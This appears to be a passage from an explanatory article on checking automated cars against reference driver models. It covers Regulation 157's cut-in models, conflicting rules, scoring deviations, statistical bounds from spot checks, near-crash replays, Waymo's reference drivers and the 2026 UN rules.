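In the aircraft case, suppose one rule requires a strong turn when the other aircraft is within 400 metres, and another requires no turn when it is more than four kilometres away. A network that advised no turn at 401 metres would satisfy both rules, so the check would miss behaviour that matters to a pilot. Even if both rules were correct and the network followed them perfectly, most of the approach would go unchecked, because neither rule applies between 400 metres and four kilometres.

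The reference can also change abruptly at the edge of its region. Model 2 brakes for a cut-in only if four conditions hold. One compares the time the other car needs to move across with the time the automated car needs to pass it. Suppose both cars are 4.5 metres long, the gap is 18 metres, the closing speed is 10 m/s, and the other car is 1.5 metres to the side. Model 2 does nothing if the other car drifts sideways at 0.53 m/s, but calls for braking at about 5 m/s² if it drifts at 0.54 m/s. An automated car that responded smoothly would deviate from the reference on one side of this threshold or the other, as the lending model did at the debt tree's cut-off.

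A local reference model defines no expected behaviour outside its region, and a program must distinguish this from an instruction to do nothing. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) implements Model 2 to apply no braking if any of the four conditions fails. One condition is that the other car's rear is ahead of the automated car's front. If the two cars overlap by a few centimetres, this condition fails and Model 2 outputs zero braking. A program that treated this output as the expected behaviour would penalise the automated car for braking.

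Such cases come up in practice. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 108 cut-in tests of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The two runs it rated "aggressive" by time to collision both began with the vehicles overlapping, by 13 and 6 centimetres. A program using Model 2 should report these starting positions as uncovered rather than record a deviation, even of zero.

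Countries adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026, and a UN official expected them to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. UN News (2026) reports that automated driving must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. That standard applies well beyond three situations, but testers still have to pick situations and decide what a competent driver would do in each. Regulation 157 also remains in use. A UN working party adopted further amendments to it in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

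### When two rules apply at once

Local rules can overlap and conflict. Suppose a car pulls in close ahead of an automated car while a lorry follows close behind. One rule requires braking at 5 m/s² or more to avoid the car in front. Another limits braking to 3 m/s² to give the lorry time to react. No deceleration satisfies both. Braking at 4 m/s² misses each limit by 1 m/s², and any other choice misses at least one of them by more. In general, if two rules are a distance g apart on some input, every model must deviate from at least one of them by at least g/2. A reviewer who found such a deviation could waste a lot of time looking for a fault in the car when the cause is the conflict between the rules.

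The rules are therefore worth comparing with each other before comparing either with the assessed model. If both are small trees, a program can find every overlap and the largest conflict exactly. Experts then have to decide which rule takes priority. The simplest method is to put the rules in order and apply the first one that fits the situation. Wei and colleagues note that an ordered list of rules is a kind of decision tree if each rule tests a single feature, so the exact methods for trees also work on such a list. The last leaf, for situations that no rule covers, has no expected output and stays out of the comparison.

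Regulation 157 contains a real conflict of this kind. Besides the driver models, it has a formula for cut-ins. If the other vehicle keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > closing speed / 12 + 0.35 seconds.

This rule measures the time to collision when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. If the other car reaches that point 12 metres ahead, the gap exceeds the limit, so the formula requires the automated car to avoid the collision. The other car left its 0.375-metre zone half a second earlier, when the gap was 17 metres. Model 1 needs 21 metres, so it crashes and classes the collision as unpreventable.

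The regulation uses "shall" for the formula but presents the driver models only as guidance, so the stricter requirement should take precedence. The regulation also ranks some of its other rules explicitly. At 60 km/h, for example, a car must normally stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle ahead. If another vehicle cuts in closer than that, the system must restore the distance at the next opportunity without harsh braking, unless an emergency manoeuvre becomes necessary. Without this ranking, every close cut-in would put the car in breach of the distance rule, however well it responded.

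An order of priority can still fail to settle the hardest case. The regulation requires the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another. When the car must either hit the vehicle in front or be hit by the lorry behind, that rule doesn't determine which is worse. The system also has a general duty to minimise risk, but a reviewer can't calculate a deviation from that duty without a way to compare the harms.

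Some rules seem to conflict only because they apply to different drivers. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) judges the same lane changes by Model 2, which represents the driver behind, and by a UN formula that applies to the car changing lanes. The formula requires a gap of

(closing speed × reaction time) + (closing speed² / (2 × the rear car's deceleration)) + (lane-changing car's speed × a time gap).

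Suppose the rear car reacts in 0.4 seconds and slows at 3 m/s², and the time gap is one second. In the cut-in above, the car changing lanes would need to be about 36 metres ahead of the rear car. If it pulls in at 25 metres, it breaks the rule that applies to it, but the driver behind can still avoid a collision and should do so. A reviewer therefore has to know which car the assessed system is driving before choosing the reference model.

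### Scoring rules that allow several actions

The deviation function compares two outputs, but many local rules permit a range of outputs. For example, a rule that requires braking at 5 m/s² or more allows 5, 6 and 7. The distance from the model's output to the nearest permitted output is a natural choice of deviation for these rules. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² then has a deviation of 2, and one that brakes at 6 has a deviation of zero. The largest deviation in a region still occurs where the model's output is highest or lowest, so finding it takes no more computation than before.

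However, a rule with only a lower limit allows excess. A car that brakes as hard as it can whenever another car comes near would pass this rule, even though it might cause rear-end collisions. Wang and colleagues warn that a careless reference driver makes the automated car risky and an overcautious one makes it less useful. An upper limit, or a second rule against braking when nothing is in the way, would catch the excess.

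Measuring the distance to the nearest permitted action fails for the "stop or turn" rule. Suppose the car must move three metres sideways to clear the obstacle. If it moves two metres and doesn't brake, it is only one metre from a permitted action, but it still hits the obstacle. The same problem arises when two aircraft rules require opposite turns, because flying straight on is halfway between them and may be the worst choice. When the permitted actions are this far apart, scoring the result of the action is safer than scoring the action itself.

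For cut-ins, the simplest result to score is whether the cars collide, but a yes-or-no label counts a light bump the same as a crash at full speed. A better score is the amount by which the automated car's impact speed exceeds the reference driver's. If the automated car hits the other vehicle at 3 m/s from 25 metres, where Model 1 avoids it, the deviation is 3 m/s. From 18 metres, where Model 1 hits at 6.7 m/s, an impact at 5 m/s gives a deviation of zero and an impact at 8 m/s gives 1.3 m/s. This score never penalises a car for doing better than the reference, whatever combination of braking and steering it used.

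Impact speed can't distinguish between cars that never crash, and their ranking depends heavily on which other measure is used. Autoware Universe avoided a collision in all 108 cut-in tests. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* rated 98 of those runs "ultra-conservative" on a scale based on the shortest time to collision, but only 20 on a scale based on the smallest gap. On the second scale, 36 runs were rated normal and 18 assertive or aggressive.

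## Spot-checking a deployed system with local references

Local references cover only a few kinds of situation, so a reviewer can use them to sample a system's behaviour but not to check all of it. A spot check of how an automated car responds to cut-ins could go as follows:

1. Choose the situations and write down how. They can be a random sample of recorded cut-ins or a hand-picked set of hard ones, but the two need separate results.
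2. Fix the reference, the deviation function and the threshold before running anything. For example, the car fails if it hits the other vehicle at a speed more than 1 m/s above the reference driver's impact speed.
3. Run the car's software and the reference driver from the same starting conditions, in simulation, on a test track or in a replay of a recorded event. Also run a car that does nothing, to find the situations that need no response.
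4. Rank the situations by deviation, largest first.
5. Ask experts to examine the top of the list and decide whether the fault lies with the car, the reference or the situation itself.
6. Record the verdicts and whatever the developer changes, then test the new version on fresh situations.

Driving companies and regulators already take the early steps. Regulation 157 supplies reference drivers and describes how to simulate them. Waymo (2022) compared its cars with a model of an always-attentive driver before removing human drivers in Chandler, downtown Phoenix and San Francisco, and later made the same comparison for new software releases.

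Ranking the results and studying the worst ones seems less standard, since many driving tests only need a pass or a fail. A University of Michigan team came close to the full cycle in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. In the team's simulations, the open-source system Autoware Universe stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts. The team told the developers, who fixed the problem.

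For other systems, the procedure is only a proposal. A hospital could start from the rule that its new model should predict at least 4.0 strokes per 100 patient-years for patients with an earlier stroke, which is the CHADS2 figure for a score of 2. It could then run 300 such patients' records through the model. This is easier than testing a car, because a prediction leaves the record unchanged, while a car that brakes changes what happens next. Judging the results would be harder, because a doctor would have to decide whether a prediction of 3.5 was a mistake or reflected something else about the patient, whereas a simulated crash is plainly bad.

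### What a clean result supports

Suppose a tester draws 300 cut-ins at random from all those that a fleet recorded last year, and the car passes every one. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of 300 passes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is about 4.9% for p = 1% and lower for higher rates, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. When there are no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of situations tested, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 situations. If the car had failed one of the 300, the bound would have been about 1.6%.

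This bound applies only to cut-ins like the ones the fleet recorded and to the software version that the tester ran. It also assumes independent draws, and 300 clips from three afternoons on one road are not independent. If the developer fixes a failure and retests the car on the same 300 cut-ins, a clean result no longer supports the bound, because the developer has adapted the car to them. The bound also limits how often the car exceeds the threshold, not by how much, so the largest deviation among the cut-ins that nobody drew could be a crash at full speed.

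A bound of 1% may also be far too weak. A fleet that meets 10,000 cut-ins a day could fail 100 times a day without exceeding it. The Michigan team puts the average human driver's crash rate at 3.0 per million miles. By the same arithmetic, a car would need about a million crash-free miles to show that its own rate was no higher.

Testing hand-picked hard cases gives no such bound, but it can reveal faults much faster. Suppose 1% of cut-ins are hard, and the car fails a fifth of those and none of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.2%, so a random sample of 300 cut-ins has about a 55% chance of missing the fault. A tester who picks 100 hard cases would expect about 20 failures. That 20% failure rate would apply only to hard cases, though, and even a clean result on them would leave the ordinary ones untested.

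A tester who knows how common the hard cases are can combine the two approaches. Suppose 1% of cut-ins are hard, and the car fails 20 of 100 hard cut-ins and none of 100 ordinary ones. The estimated overall failure rate is then 1% of 20%, or 0.2%. The upper bound is much higher, because 100 passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3% on ordinary cut-ins.

The Michigan team used a more elaborate version called importance sampling. They made the surrounding vehicles in their simulation behave dangerously more often than real drivers do, then corrected the crash rate for this. They estimated that Autoware Universe would crash 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The correction depends on realistic simulated traffic. Without the extra dangerous manoeuvres, the simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles for human drivers, close to the real figure.

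### Replaying near-crashes

Any failure rate also depends on how the reference defines a failure. Olleja and colleagues tested the two driver models in Regulation 157 on 38 real near-crashes from US roads. In each one, another car had cut in and the driver had braked in time. They removed the driver's braking from each recording, so the car kept a constant speed, and let each model decide when to brake. The other car followed its recorded path whatever the model did.

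Model 1, which waits and then brakes hard, braked later than the person in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked. The median delay was 0.5 seconds. It crashed in three events, all with the other car moving sideways quickly, and Model 1 takes the same time to react however fast a car cuts in. Model 2, which brakes in proportion to the risk, never crashed. It braked earlier than the person in 28 of the 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds over all 38.

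Model 1's three crashes in 38 events understate the problem, because a car that did nothing would have avoided contact in 14 of them. Model 1 crashed in three of the 24 events that needed a response, or one in eight. An automated car that crashed in the same three events would pass a check against Model 1 but fail one against Model 2 or against the people who avoided crashing.

The sample included only events in which the driver avoided a crash, which could bias it against Model 1, but the effect is probably small because only three of the 685 initial events were crashes. Other biases may favor Model 1. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and the recording system could miss people who noticed the danger early and slowed down gently. Olleja and colleagues think their drivers were closer to average, or worse, than to "competent and careful". If so, a careful driver should brake earlier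 than they did, which counts further against Model 1 and partly justifies Model 2's early braking. Even so, Model 2 braked more than two seconds before the person in five events, and in one it reacted to a car two lanes away.

The researchers left out events in which the driver steered to safety, because neither model can steer. So a driver might be able to swerve to avoid a crash that both models classify as unpreventable.

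### How many collisions each reference excuses

Konstantinos Mattas and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared four references in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*. In addition to Models 1 and 2, they simulated a driver based on the regulation's cut-in formula and one based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the company Mobileye. The RSS driver brakes hard whenever another vehicle is too close both lengthways and sideways.

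The references were tested on 99 severe cut-ins that drones had filmed on German motorways. No driver in the recordings crashed, so a good reference should classify all 99 as preventable. RSS and Model 2 did, but the formula classified 14 as unpreventable and Model 1 classified nine that way. In the cases that the formula and Model 1 got wrong, the real drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s², which suggests that they had anticipated the danger and slowed down early.

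This test can show that a reference is too lenient but not that it is too strict, since a reference that classified every collision as preventable would get a perfect score. Mattas and colleagues therefore also ran the references on 243,897 pairs of cars that stayed in neighbouring lanes. Model 2 braked for 15,782 of them (6.5%), RSS for 786 (0.3%), Model 1 for three and the formula for none. Mattas and colleagues, who had proposed Model 2, point out that its unnecessary braking was mostly gentle, while RSS braked hard.

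Hard braking can cause a collision. In some simulations with a slow cut-in, the RSS driver braked and was hit, although it would have passed safely if it had kept its speed.

Two other studies ran the same four references on different cut-ins. *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO* (Alms, Couéraud and Wagner, 2024) used a grid of artificial cut-ins. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) took 362 recorded cut-ins and simulated each with ten starting gaps, from 2 seconds down to 0.2. The table shows how often each reference crashed.

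| Reference | 99 severe cut-ins (Mattas and colleagues) | Artificial low-speed cut-ins (Alms and colleagues) | Recorded cut-ins with altered gaps (de Gelder and Op den Camp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation's formula | 14% | 14.9% | 9.6% |
| Model 1 | 9% | 25.5% | 14.9% |
| RSS | 0% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| Model 2 | 0% | 5.6% | 10.7% |

The researchers selected or created difficult cases, so these percentages don't describe ordinary traffic, but they do show how much the choice of reference matters. On the artificial cut-ins, almost five times as many collisions count as excusable under Model 1 as under RSS. Alms and colleagues add that even a simple real system could in some cases perform better than the regulation requires.

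The ranking also depends on the situations tested and the definition of failure. The formula was more lenient than Model 1 on the severe recorded cut-ins but stricter in the other two studies. When de Gelder and Op den Camp counted every run in which the time to collision fell below one second as a failure, the formula failed in 62% of cut-ins and Model 1 in 13%.

Two versions of a reference model can share a name but behave differently. According to Olleja and colleagues, Model 1 takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that a car is cutting in. Mattas and colleagues have it wait until the car has moved another 0.72 metres sideways. The two versions agree if the car drifts at 1.8 m/s, but at 1 m/s the second takes 0.32 seconds longer. In the earlier example, with a closing speed of 10 m/s, Model 1 would then need a gap of about 24 metres instead of 21. An automated car that crashed from 22 metres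 would fail against the first version but be excused under the second. A reviewer should therefore record the exact code along with the name.

### When a simplified scenario changes the verdict

Testers often reduce a recorded event to a few numbers that they can vary. For a cut-in, Regulation 157 uses the starting speeds and positions and assumes that the other car keeps its speed. To check whether this simplification changes the results, De Gelder and Op den Camp ran each reference on both the recorded movements and a simplified version.

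They treated the recorded version as the truth and measured recall and precision. Recall is the share of failures in the recorded version that also occur in the simplified one, and precision is the share of failures in the simplified version that also occur in the recorded one. Suppose a reference fails in 100 recorded events, and after simplification it fails in 80 of those and 40 others. Recall is then 80% and precision is 67%. For a safety check, low recall is worse than low precision because the simplified test misses dangerous cases.

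For cut-ins, adding the other car's average acceleration brought the results closer to those from the recordings. Treating the lane change as instantaneous usually moved them further away, because the reference had less time to react and failed where it would otherwise have passed. For sudden braking, the regulation-style simplification described the car ahead by its starting speed, final speed and average deceleration. Its errors were mostly of the more dangerous kind. It missed many failures, possibly because an average hides the moments when a car brakes hardest.

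Perfect agreement between the two versions can also be meaningless. De Gelder and Op den Camp simulated 482 recorded braking events with ten starting gaps each. The formula driver failed the one-second test in 4,819 of these 4,820 simulations, so almost any simplification would have reproduced its results. The formula was written for cut-ins, so this example also shows the danger of using a local reference outside its region.

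De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that Regulation 157 require testers to justify how they simplify scenarios. They also suggest replaying some events in full alongside the simplified ones, which would help. But the recordings contained no near-collisions, so the researchers had to shorten the gaps to create danger, and real drivers might have behaved differently at those distances. Olleja (2026) found in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* that crashes generated from records of safe driving can differ substantially from real crashes and tend to be less severe.

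### Waymo's reference drivers

Waymo's older reference is NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It represents a driver who is never tired or distracted, which is a higher standard than the average person meets. To pass, Waymo's system has to do well enough against NIEON on both collisions overall and collisions that cause injury.

Waymo sets the standard for its own cars, because it can make this test stricter or easier by changing how quickly NIEON responds. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the response-time formula starts from a higher value for conflicts with vehicles than for conflicts with vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. NIEON therefore reacts later to vehicles, which makes that part of the test easier. There may be good reasons for this difference, since a pedestrian has no protection in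 a crash.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor to NIEON called ReD, for "Reference Driver". NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react. ReD also chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both, and can slow down before a conflict develops. It runs without human annotation, so Waymo could apply it to thousands of scenarios.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind ReD. The model driver predicts several ways the other car might move and keeps to its plan while events match those predictions. When enough surprise has built up, it searches a limited number of options for a new plan. The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of conflict, then tested it without further changes on a third, in which a car turns into the driver's path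 at a junction. The model's typical reaction times were within about 0.2 seconds of people's. The human samples were small, with 21 to 26 people in each version of the two conflicts the researchers compared most closely.

The reference model's settings can change the result of a check. In one experiment, an oncoming car swerved straight towards the driver. Most people in the driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. When the researchers increased the number of plans the model evaluated tenfold, it crashed in 51.6%. An automated car that crashed in 65% of runs would therefore do better than the model with the original setting but worse than the model with the higher one.

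A tester has to decide whether a reference should do what people do or what they ought to do. A tester who uses a realistic model will excuse a collision that most people would have had, even if a better driver could have avoided it. But removing human limits doesn't always produce a better reference. Without uncertainty about the oncoming car's path, the model avoided every crash by swerving early. Schumann and colleagues point out that the same swerve could have caused a crash if the other car had returned to its lane. A tester who judged references only by the outcomes of recorded events would have preferred this overconfident version.

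Four of the paper's seven authors worked at Waymo, so outside tests would be valuable. Waymo has released the research code under a licence for non-commercial use, including benchmarking in academic papers. Outsiders can test the model on other conflicts, but they would also need Waymo's settings to check the company's verdicts on its own cars.

### Untested references, chosen scenarios and gaps

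Evidence from near-crashes supports the objection that regulators adopted reference drivers before anyone had tested them properly. One response is to replace the human model with a physical limit. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a driving benchmark, calls a collision unavoidable if steady braking at up to 8 m/s² along the car's original path could not prevent it. *BADAS-3.0* (2026) finds the last moment at which braking at 6 m/s² would prevent a collision and tests systems from that moment and slightly earlier.

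Setting these limits doesn't require a theory of human attention, but it does require assumptions about braking and steering. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, braking at 8 m/s² takes 6.25 metres and braking at 6 m/s² takes 8.3 metres. Both figures assume immediate full braking and no steering. These assumptions may matter little if few cases are near the limit. In *ReactBench-AD*, unavoidable collisions occurred only when the hazard was half a second ahead, and excluding them changed the measured improvements by at most 0.2 percentage points.

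A physical limit also can't show whether a system brakes unnecessarily. *BADAS-3.0* addresses this with 356 pairs of simulated scenarios. To pass a pair, a system has to avoid the collision without a false alarm, so one that braked at everything would fail.

Another objection is that developers can choose scenarios in which their system does well. In the Michigan tests, Autoware Universe avoided a collision in every cut-in test, but it hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases. A developer who published only the cut-in results would have reported no collisions. Overall, the system passed six of the 14 kinds of test.

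Outside testers can prevent this by choosing the scenarios themselves. The Michigan team set the difficulty by comparing the braking each case required with how hard people brake in similar recorded events. It left out cases that required harder braking than people had managed, and ran more tests on the harder cases it kept. Mattas and colleagues report a proposal to let the authorities that approve cars test any scenario they like, so that manufacturers can't design for a known list. A published rule for drawing random cases would also prevent that, and would provide the statistical bound that a chosen list can't.

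Even independent testers miss problems that their scenarios don't cover. The types of crash covered by the Michigan tests made up only 63.3% of those reported in the surrounding county in 2021. Researchers can fill some gaps with new references. In *Safety assessment for autonomous vehicles*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) built an interpretable reference driver for merging onto a motorway, which the models in Regulation 157 can't handle. They found that it merged more safely than people did. But researchers have to validate each new reference. Simulating whole trips also helps, because it can reveal problems in places where nobody thought to write a rule, as it did at the roundabouts.

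### Reference drivers in the UN rules of 2026

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the UN's new rules as built around a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Manufacturers also need a system for managing safety. The safety case could include a comparison with a reference driver, alongside other tests and records from the road.

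The new regulation is number 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Countries are also still amending Regulation 157, which has a rule against causing "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions. The driver models help interpret that rule. A British proposal from May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would clarify the rule and require manufacturers to report critical incidents to the authority that approved the car.

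Olleja still describes the two driver models as part of Regulation 157, but adds that nobody has confirmed that they represent competent and careful drivers. Experts are also still debating whether regulations should use such models, according to Olleja. A UN working group will discuss "competent and careful driver assessments" in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.
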